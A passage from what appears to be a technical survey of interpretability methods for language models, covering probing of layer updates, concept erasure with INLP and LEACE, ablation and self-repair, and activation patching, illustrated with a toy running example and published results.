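| (y, 0) | (2y+n, n) | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| (−y, 0) | (n, n) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The update (−n, 0) is independent of y, so no probe can predict y from it, yet it makes y perfectly readable for reader A. The update (y, 0) gives a perfect probe score but adds no information, because a linear probe could already recover y from the state. It does help reader A by making y larger relative to n. The update (−y, 0) also gives a perfect score, but it deletes y from the stream.

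Measurements by Oskin suggest that repetition of the kind in the third row is common. For each layer of a 12-layer model, Oskin fitted a single matrix that predicts the next state from the current one at the same position, then tested it on new positions. At the median layer, this fixed linear map explained 74% of the update, or 63% when it had to be a pure rotation. When the map's prediction replaced one layer's output at the position of interest, the model still chose the same next token in a median of 92% of cases.

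The 74% is a share of length, which corresponds to about 55% of squared length, the scale R² uses. The measure also favors the map, because it takes only the direction from the predicted update and fits the length separately at each position. Even so, a large part of what these layers add is a reworked version of their input.

This matters for probes because a linear map can preserve everything that a linear probe reads. Suppose a layer's update is exactly u = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights w on the earlier state then has a twin on the update:

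w·h = (M⁻¹)ᵀw·u.

The two probes give identical scores on every input, so the probe on the update succeeds even if the property entered the stream many layers earlier. Real updates contain other things too, so the scores don't match exactly. Oskin's model is much smaller than Qwen3-8B, so we can't assume the 74% applies to the experiment on abstract rules.

### Conditioning on what was already there

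Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a way to give credit only for what is new. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the state h, and a second probe on B with zeros in place of h. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional V-information,

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h),

which is what the state adds for a given family of probes when the baseline is already available. The older practice is to train one probe on B alone and one on h alone and subtract. That penalises a state for having lost something that the baseline still contains. A state that held only the parts of speech that the word itself leaves open would look worse than the word's embedding, even though it contains exactly what the embedding lacks.

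Hewitt and Liang had suggested that ELMo's first layer beats its second on part of speech partly because word identity is easier to read there. Plain subtraction of the embedding baseline gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap came from information that the embedding already had. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information appears to fade in the upper layers under plain subtraction. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the part that the embedding supplies accounts for most of this fading, while the part that depends on context persists much further up. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embedding changed little.

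The same method can test a single layer if the baseline is the state just before it. The result is then the same whether the probe sees the new state or the update, since the new state is the baseline plus the update. The method correctly gives zero bits for the repeated update (y, 0), and it gives the full bit for the MLP that computes XOR.

How much the update (−n, 0) adds about y depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the full earlier state, a linear probe gains nothing, because it could already subtract one coordinate from the other. If the baseline is only the first coordinate, y+n, which is all that reader A receives, 0.51 bits of uncertainty about y remain, and the update removes them all. Hewitt and colleagues prove that a variable adds nothing if it is independent of the label and the baseline taken together. Here −n is independent of y but not of the pair (y, y+n), so the update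 can make y readable even though it carries no information about y on its own.

Conditional probing cannot detect a loss of information, because the probe can always use the earlier state. The update (−y, 0) therefore scores zero bits rather than a negative number, even though it erases y. Detecting the deletion requires probing the new state by itself as well.

### Removing a component and probing again

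None of these methods intervenes in the model. A more direct test is to remove a component's update, rerun the later layers and check whether a probe on one of them can still decode the information. It matters whether one keeps the old probe or trains a new one.

In the version of the running example where layer 3 writes (−n, 0), the best probe of the final state (y, n) has weights (1, 0). Without layer 2, the state is (0, n), and neither this probe nor a new one can recover y. Without layer 3, the state is (y+n, n). The old probe's accuracy falls to 84.1%, but a new probe with weights (1, −1) is always correct. So layer 2 supplied the information, and layer 3 put it into the form that the old probe reads. The old probe's accuracy alone can't distinguish these roles, because it drops when either layer is removed.

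Running the later layers again after removing an update also matters. Subtracting layer 1's update (n, n) from the final state leaves (y−n, 0), from which y can be recovered only 84.1% of the time, so layer 1 looks like a partial source of y. If one removes the update and runs layer 3 again, layer 3 reads zero in the second coordinate and writes nothing. The final state is then (y, 0), from which y is perfectly readable. Subtraction alone is reliable only when no later component has read the update.

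Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of removal. In one experiment, they skipped a layer and ran all the layers above it. In another, they subtracted the layer's update from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that later layer. In both, they measured how much the later layer's update changed relative to its normal size. Removing middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. This shows that later layers depend on what the middle layers write, but the measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. In the running example, removing the layer that writes n would also disturb a later layer that reads n. To tie the result to abstract rules, one would need to check whether a probe for the rule fails after the removal.

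Removing a component can also fail to show that it wrote the property. Suppose the third layer is an attention head that fetches y from the same earlier token as layer 2 and writes (y, 0) again. Removing either layer alone leaves y perfectly decodable, so you have to remove both to see where it came from. In trained models, later components may also change their own output to compensate for a removed component, an effect called self-repair.

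Setting an update to zero may put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Replacing the update with the same component's update on another input is less disruptive. If this swap makes layer 2 write −y instead of y, and flips the prediction of a probe at a later layer, then the probe's information about y came through layer 2.

### Copying and computing

In the running example, an attention head in layer 2 wrote y at the position of interest by copying it from an earlier token, where it was already available, so layer 2 did not compute y. To distinguish copying from computing, one has to probe the other positions and find out what the head moves.

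Probing the base-digit models leads to a plausible but misleading guess about how they compute the answer. The quotient was easiest to decode at the position of D, and the final answer at an output position near the top of the network, with an R² of 0.94. These results suggest that the model computes the quotient at D's position and that attention then copies it to the output, where later layers take the remainder.

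Darade and Thorat tested this by changing only what the output positions received from D's position. While the model worked on one problem, they replaced the vectors that attention reads from D's position with those from another problem. When the other problem had a different N, the quotient at D's position was generally different, but the model still gave the original answer every time. The same was true when only B differed. When only D differed, the model switched to the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases.

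So attention copied the value of D and not the quotient, even though the quotient was readable at the source position. A search for the smallest set of attention connections that preserves most of the model's accuracy supported this by showing that N, B and D reached the output positions along mostly separate routes and met only there. The result rules out one route for the quotient but doesn't show how the output positions combine the three numbers.

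### When a later layer deletes what an earlier one wrote

Deleting an earlier update frees space in the residual stream, which is why Elhage and colleagues called it memory management. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To track how much of a component's update b remains in a later state a, they used the projection ratio

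PR(a, b) = (a·b) / ‖b‖².

The ratio is 1 if the update is still there in full and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of the third. Six of that sublayer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's update.

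A negative projection could be a coincidence, so the researchers checked whether the six heads were responding to the first one. They subtracted the first head's output from the states that the six heads copy from and changed nothing else. The ratio stayed at 0.91, which means most of the deletion depended on the six heads reading the first head's output.

Direct attribution fails when a later layer deletes an update, because the method is only valid if the update survives to the output. In the running example, if layer 3 writes (−y, 0), the attribution along (1, 0) is y for layer 2 and −y for layer 3. Both terms are correct, but someone who looks only at layer 2 will conclude that its update carries y to the output, when none of y gets there. In GELU-4L, the first head's apparent contributions to the model's choice between its top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the heads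 that deleted its output. On average, the deleting heads cancelled about 61% of its apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which the error is easy to see. After a sentence about something in a cupboard "either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and by direct attribution the first head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated pieces of text, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head can't have been responding to the cupboard. The same replacement greatly reduced the scores of four other heads that had scored highly on such prompts.

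The study covers one head in one small model, and the replacement test suggests that the head's output along these directions was nearly constant. The example therefore shows the deletion of a vector more clearly than the deletion of information about the text. The paper recommends averaging attributions over varied prompts and checking them with activation patching, which also captures effects that pass through later components.

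### Directions that change from layer to layer

Additive attribution uses the same direction at every layer. The terms always sum to the final score, but an early component's term may be close to zero only because the model expresses the property along another direction at that depth. In the 12-layer models of *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, concept directions turned by about 29° from one layer to the next. Oskin fitted a single rotation between each pair of adjacent layers, using ordinary token states without reference to the concepts. These rotations predicted the concepts' directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that the directions stay the same.

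A layer can change the direction of the state without turning the vectors already in the stream. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin added a vector to the state before layer 3 and tracked the change it caused. The cosine between that change and the original vector was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. At each distance checked, the change was closer to the original vector than to a copy turned along with the states. The original vector kept its direction, and later layers added their own responses to it. The cosine at the end of the network was lowest for vectors added before layer 2, at 0.11.

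A probe's direction can change even when the property's direction does not. When layer 3 of the running example writes (−n, 0), y still lies along (1, 0), but the best probe turns by 45°, from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The old probe now computes y − n and is right only 84.1% of the time. A researcher who saw its accuracy drop might conclude that layer 3 had rewritten y, although layer 2 wrote it and layer 3 only removed some noise.

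Trained models often have a block of layers in which a probe trained on one layer also works on the others. In a transformer trained on Sudoku, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on each other's layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model's preferences, with one direction that works from the middle of the network to the late layers and early probes that transfer poorly. It is reasonable to use a fixed direction within such a block. The form of the information becomes stable at the start of the block, but the information itself may already be present in earlier layers.

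A probe can also fail to transfer because the average state has shifted, which puts its threshold in the wrong place even if its direction is still good. The Sudoku study had this problem when it moved probes to later positions in the text, so it also scored them by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, which does not depend on the threshold.

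## Testing use by removing the information

Finding the layer that wrote a property doesn't show that anything reads it. One test is to delete the property from the state, run the remaining layers on the edited state and see whether the output gets worse. Nearly any edit does some damage, so the researcher also makes a random edit of matching size. If later computation uses the property Z, then

damage from erasing Z > damage from the random edit.

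The comparison depends on the eraser removing all of the property and nothing else. If part of the property remains, the test can miss that the model uses it. Removing other information as well can make an unused property look used. Several results of this test changed when researchers repeated it with better erasers.

### Removing one probe direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which builds an eraser from linear probes:

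1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict Z.
2. Remove the part of every state that lies along w, so that h becomes h′ = h − w(w·h)/‖w‖². Now w·h′ = 0, and the probe gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states, since other directions may still predict Z, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

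The method is named after the probe's nullspace, the set of states that the probe scores as zero. When a property has more than two values, the probe has one weight vector for each, so each round can remove up to one direction per value.

In the running example, the state is (y+n, n) and the first probe has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, y/2 + n. A new probe can still recover y 69.1% of the time, so INLP needs a second round. The second probe has weights (1, 1), and removing its direction leaves (0, 0), which erases n as well as y.

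Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, trying to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can use.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

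In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the final states and measured how often the output layer still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

They added two controls. One removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The other restores the erased property by attaching a learned vector for the correct label to each state and fine-tuning the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

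| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, unedited | After erasure | After random removal | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
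| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Erasing information about coarse part of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 4. Erasing information about phrase starts did not lower it at all, although a linear probe could find them with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label. Phrase starts are therefore linearly decodable from the state but make no measurable difference to what the output layer computes from it.

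The kinds of errors also suggest that BERT uses part of speech. In a second version of the experiment, which masked the target word, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". General damage to the states wouldn't affect function words so much more than nouns, and removing random directions left accuracy on determiners at 84%.

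Elazar and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (the rank correlation is close to zero, p = 0.871). They tested only six properties, so a rank correlation would have to exceed 0.8 to be significant. Their measure of importance, the accuracy lost when a property is erased, is also doubtful because it ranks the six properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed. Counting only the loss beyond that caused by random removal raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58. This is still not significant, but it gives little support to the claim that the two are unrelated.

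The result for grammatical relations shows the problem most clearly. INLP removed 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was nearly as destructive. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the erasure had destroyed much other information. In the masked version, the rounds nominally removed 820 directions, more than the state has, and accuracy was 4.67% after either INLP or random removal. The second round of INLP in the running example likewise deletes the whole state, as would removing any two random directions.

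### Making the smallest edit that works

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every value of the property. To prevent linear probes from recovering the property, an eraser therefore only has to make those averages equal.

The proof that equal averages are enough relies on losses such as cross-entropy being convex. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss of its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average state. If all classes have the same average state, the probe therefore can't do better than by making that one prediction for every input.

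For the other direction, if the class averages differ, the state covaries with the label. The best constant guess sets all of the probe's weights to zero, and moving them slightly in the direction of that covariance lowers the cross-entropy, so the constant guess is not the best linear probe.

An eraser therefore only has to bring the covariance between state and label to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that does this while changing the states as little as possible, among all edits that apply a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector:

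r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average state. The matrix W whitens the states, which makes their coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. P projects the result onto the directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The formula becomes simpler for a property with two values. Let a be the covariance of the state with the label, which is the pattern from the discussion of probe directions, and let w = Σ⁻¹a be the least-squares probe, which is the filter. Then

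r(h) = h − a · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·a).

LEACE measures the property with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. A round of INLP uses the filter for both steps. *Mean projection* uses the pattern for both, by removing the direction that joins the class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed mean projection and found that a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other relations between words less.

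In the running example, a = (1, 0), w = (1, −1), w·h = y and w·a = 1, so LEACE subtracts (y, 0) and leaves (n, n). The table compares the three edits. Reader A outputs the sign of the first coordinate and uses y, while reader B outputs the sign of the second coordinate and does not use y. We assume that a reader gives a fixed answer when its input is zero.

| Edit | Resulting state | New linear probe for y | Reader A recovers y | Reader B recovers y | Reader A's output changes | Reader B's output changes |
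|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (y+n, n) | 100% | 84.1% | 50% | – | – |
| Project out the probe direction | (y/2+n, y/2+n) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% |
| Project out the mean difference | (0, n) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 34.1% | 0% |

Projecting out the probe direction gives the wrong answer about whether each reader uses y. The projection puts part of y into the second coordinate, so reader B's accuracy rises from chance to 69.1%. Reader B's output also changes more often than reader A's, although only reader A uses y.

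Mean projection correctly leaves reader B's answers unchanged. But reader A also loses n, so half of its answers change, and the test overstates how much reader A depends on y. After LEACE, the state is exactly what layer 1 wrote before layer 2 added y. Reader A falls to chance because it has lost only y.

### When other properties vary with the erased one

LEACE works perfectly here because y and n are independent. Suppose instead that the state is (t, y), where t is another property that is either +1 or −1 and matches y 90% of the time. LEACE removes y and the part of t that y predicts, leaving (t − 0.8y, 0). When t is +1, the first coordinate is 0.2 if y is +1 and 1.8 if y is −1.

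Before the edit, the answer of a reader that checks whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 depends only on t. The edit changes that answer on 45% of inputs, so the reader appears to use y. After the edit, y is still perfectly readable among inputs with the same t, even though no linear probe trained on all the inputs can beat a constant guess.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. When two binary properties are associated, no edit can equalise one property's class averages both overall and within each value of the other, unless it also removes all linear information about the other. They found the same problem in image models applied to chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. After they erased information about the tube with LEACE, they could still detect the tube among patients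 with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers became worse at predicting the diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis recovered most of that loss. In a test of use, the simplest remedy is again to balance the data.

### The BERT results with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94.1% without any edit.

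| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those experiments give no evidence of use. With mean projection and LEACE, erasure always did more damage than random removal. Restoring the labels also brought accuracy back to about 97% each time, compared with 87% for grammatical relations after INLP.

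The conclusion that BERT's output layer uses part of speech is therefore still supported, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original study and only 4 to 7 with the newer erasers. A new linear probe could not decode part of speech after the smaller edits either; it was less accurate than always guessing the most common tag. Most of the original drop must have come from losing something other than linearly decodable part of speech.

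The random control is also weaker than it looks, because removing 12 random directions from a 768-dimensional state removes only 1.6% of its variance on average. The 12 directions that separate parts of speech may carry far more, in which case removing them changes the state more than the control does. A stricter control would change the states by the same amount, for instance by erasing an unrelated property.

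The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. The *LEACE* paper used both INLP and LEACE to erase coarse part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes, by contrast, find part of speech most easily in earlier layers.

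### Why erasure can miss a property that the model uses

Erasing a property from one state tests only the components that read that state. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer made no difference to its predictions, but Elazar and colleagues suspected that earlier layers had already used them. When they erased phrase starts from each layer in turn, with the target word masked, the erasure had the largest effect at the middle layers 5 and 7. So the final-layer result doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries.

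A model can also restore what an eraser removed. If layer 3 of the running example fetches y again, erasing y after layer 2 may hardly change the output. The researcher then has to erase y at the earlier position as well, or in every layer that could copy it.

Elazar and colleagues observed such a recovery in BERT. They erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above it. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than without the erasure. Since the edit covered every ordinary word in the sentence, the later layers must have rebuilt the property from traces that linear probes miss, or from the special tokens the researchers left unedited.

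*Concept scrubbing*, which the *LEACE* paper introduced, is meant to prevent this by erasing the property at every layer. It fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, computes the next layer from the edited states and fits a new eraser there. It has to go layer by layer because each edit changes the states of all later layers.

Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B with LEACE raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, so a study using only that eraser would have greatly overstated the effect. But in Pythia-12B, scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies and ignores context. A model that had lost only part of speech should still get some help from context,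 so the scrubbing probably damaged other computations too.

**Self-repair.** Later components can also compensate for a removal, which hides its effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's update with its update on another prompt and recorded how every later layer's contribution to the predicted token's score changed. Often a later attention layer contributed more, while MLPs that had been lowering the score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost score.

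Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's own contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes removing a head that had contributed to the correct token's score raised that score.

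Part of the effect comes from normalisation, which divides the state by a measure of its size before it reaches the output layer. Removing a head's update usually makes the state smaller, and dividing by a smaller number increases what remains. Suppose a token's score is 20 and the head contributes 0.5. If the divisor shrinks enough to raise the remaining 19.5 by 2%, the score becomes 19.89, so it falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution, though they treat this as a rough figure.

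Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's effect. If a head adds x to a token's score and a neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

Such opposition is common even when nobody removes anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven families of models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's update, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. Changing the strength of one layer's update also changed the next layer's correction.

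These experiments removed components or changed their updates, and erasing a property may not trigger equally strong compensation. But an eraser also changes what later components read and usually makes the state smaller, so the same mechanisms can operate. McGrath and colleagues caution against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect, and this applies to properties too.

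**Nonlinear traces.** LEACE can also leave a property intact. In the earlier XOR example, the state before the MLP is (b, c, 0), where b and c are independent random bits. The average state is (½, ½, 0) whether the bits differ or agree, so LEACE removes nothing. The output depends only on XOR, which the MLP still computes, so the output doesn't change. This could be mistaken for evidence that the model doesn't use XOR at this point.

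More powerful erasers might remove such traces. But the *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

### Checking what an eraser did

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) proposes two scores for checking an edit before drawing conclusions from it. Completeness measures how thoroughly the edit changed the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changed another property. (This selectivity is different from the selectivity of control tasks.) Both scores use validation probes trained on separate, unedited states in which the two properties vary independently.

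After a perfect erasure, a validation probe for a property with two values should give each a probability of one half. If p is the probability it gives to one of them, then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − ½|.

Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the shift in the other probe's probabilities to the largest possible shift. The edit's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys". They compared INLP and a related eraser called RLACE with methods that change the property to its other value. One of these, AlterRep, uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the state to the opposite side of each probe's boundary.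 In the final layer, the scores were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erases) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (changes the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. It might do so even if the subject's number were no longer in the state. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on a state without a number.

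The running example shows how this can lower the score. A validation probe trained on the original states has weights (1, −1). After mean projection, the state is (0, n) and the probe computes −n. It will often predict one value of y with high confidence, although the state no longer contains any information about y. A new probe trained on the projected states would perform at chance, as it should. The low score is still a useful warning, because the model's own readers are also fixed and may respond just as arbitrarily to an unfamiliar state.

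Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, which would get a completeness of 1 in the running example. They found that no method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its own method, HDMI, reached perfect completeness, but an older method was more selective on one kind of sentence.

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers who edit states directly often can't be sure they have changed only the intended property. Amini and colleagues instead edit the sentence. To change the gender of a Spanish noun, for example, they turn "el programador talentoso" into "la programadora talentosa", adjusting every word that has to agree. The model then computes the new states from a real sentence.

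Adding such rewritten sentences to the data cut accuracy from above 90% to around 60% for probes that predict gender from a representation of the whole sentence. Much of the original accuracy must have come from other words that tend to occur with one gender. But rewriting a sentence can change the states at many layers and positions at once, so it doesn't show which of those states the model relies on.

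## Testing use by swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching gives the model a different value of a property, whereas erasure removes the property. The researcher copies all or part of a state from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the answer changes to match the copied value. The copied activations come from a real input, so the researcher doesn't have to decide what a state without, for example, grammatical number should look like.

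### Copying a whole state

Take two sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The first is the base input and calls for "is". The second is the source input and calls for "are". Patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source input and store its state at one layer and position, for instance at the subject after layer 10.
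2. Run the model on the base input up to the same layer and replace the state at the subject with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the output from the new state and from the base run's states at all other positions.
4. Compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those of the ordinary base run.

A convenient measure is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer:

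z = log [ p(are) / p(is) ].

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, define the total effect T as the change in z when the whole input changes from base to source, and G as the change in z when only the state at the chosen place changes. If z is −3 for the base and +3 for the source, T is 6. If copying the subject's state from the source into the base raises z to 1.5, G is 4.5, or 75% of T.

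At the last layer and last position, G equals T exactly, because only the output layer follows and it reads nothing else. Elsewhere G is usually smaller, since the other positions still carry the base input. In the running example, with its state (y+n, n), suppose as before that layer 3 fetches y again and adds it to the first coordinate. That coordinate then ends at n−2 for a base with y = −1 and at n+2 for a source with y = +1. If a researcher swaps y after layer 2, layer 3 still fetches the base's −1, and the coordinate ends at n, halfway between the two. A small effect may therefore mean that the property has a second route to the output.

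A successful patch shows that the copied state is sufficient to change the answer when everything else stays as in the base run. Removal tests whether the state is necessary, and the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model stores two copies of a property and answers "yes" if at least one of them is +1. Copying +1 into either place turns a "no" into a "yes", so each copy is sufficient, but deleting one copy from an input where both are +1 changes nothing. If the model instead answers "yes" only when both copies are +1, deleting one turns a "yes" into a "no", but copying one into a "no" input has no effect.

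Copying a whole state also transfers every other difference between the two inputs. In the running example, reader B outputs the sign of the second coordinate and ignores y. Its output still changes half the time when n differs between base and source, but never when n is the same. Researchers therefore build pairs that differ in a single property.

### Counting objects in images

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared activation patching with linear probes in a vision transformer. This type of model cuts an image into squares, treats each square as a token and adds an extra token, called CLS, which it uses to produce its answer. They trained the model to count the black shapes in an image, from one to ten, and it made no errors.

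In the middle layers, linear probes recovered the count only weakly from the tokens that cover objects, but patching these tokens changed the model's answer. In the final layers, the probes' accuracy on these tokens rose above 90%, while patching them had no effect. Probes of the CLS token exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

In one experiment, Huang and Chang used an image with objects A and B and a copy of it without B. They copied A's middle-layer state from the first image into the run on the second, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. Since A looks the same in both images, its state must have contained something about the rest of the image by the middle layers.

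The architecture explains much of the mismatch. After the last attention sublayer, the model no longer uses the object tokens, so their contents can't affect the output. The CLS token in the middle layers resembles the running example with a second fetch, because later layers can still add information from the base image's object tokens. Huang and Chang offer a similar account but call it preliminary.

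The weak probe scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Each probe had to tell ten counts apart using a single object token, while the main patching experiments only contrasted one object with two. A token could carry enough information to separate one object from two but not to separate all ten counts. Tests with more objects suggest that the information was imprecise. When the source image had three objects and the base image had one, copying the state of the shape they shared raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The patterns held in 20 pairs of images, all tested on one small model.

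### Copying one direction

A state holds many properties, so researchers often copy only part of it. Let h be the base run's state, h′ the source run's state and d a direction of length 1. Patching along d gives

h + d [d · (h′ − h)].

The patched state has the source's component along d and the base's component in every direction perpendicular to d. Using several mutually perpendicular directions instead of d copies the source's component in the subspace they span.

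The formula uses the same direction to measure the difference and to write it. In the running example this causes the problem already familiar from steering along a probe's direction. Let the base be (n−1, n), with y = −1, and the source (n′+1, n′), with y = +1. Reader A takes the first coordinate as its input and reader B the second:

| What the researcher copies | Resulting state | Average change in reader A's input | Average change in reader B's input |
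|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (n′+1, n′) | +2 | 0 |
| The part along (1, −1) | (n, n−1) | +1 | −1 |
| The part along (1, 1) | (n′, n′+1) | +1 | +1 |
| The part along (1, 0) | (n′+1, n) | +2 | 0 |
| y alone | (n+1, n) | +2 | 0 |

Patching along the perfect probe's direction, (1, −1), puts half of the change into the second coordinate. Patching along (1, 0) moves both readers correctly on average, but it also copies the source input's n into the first coordinate.

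The swap in the last row needs two directions: it measures y in both inputs with the filter (1, −1), then writes the difference between them along the pattern (1, 0), as LEACE does when it erases. Equivalently, one can change coordinates to (first − second, second), which is (y, n), swap the first entry between inputs, and change back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes patching in this general form, which allows any invertible change of coordinates. The usual implementations allow only rotations and reflections, so they can't perform the swap in the last row.

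### Learning which part to copy

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the direction from the model's own output. It starts with a random direction and keeps the model's weights frozen. For many pairs of inputs, it patches along the current direction and then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to minimise the average of

−log p(source's answer | base input, patched along d).

The researcher then tests the direction on new pairs. DAS learns a subspace by training a rotation of the whole state, swapping the first few rotated coordinates and rotating back.

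DAS can also test a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows. If the hypothesized algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, we can work out what answer it would give if that variable took its value from another input. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model gives that answer.

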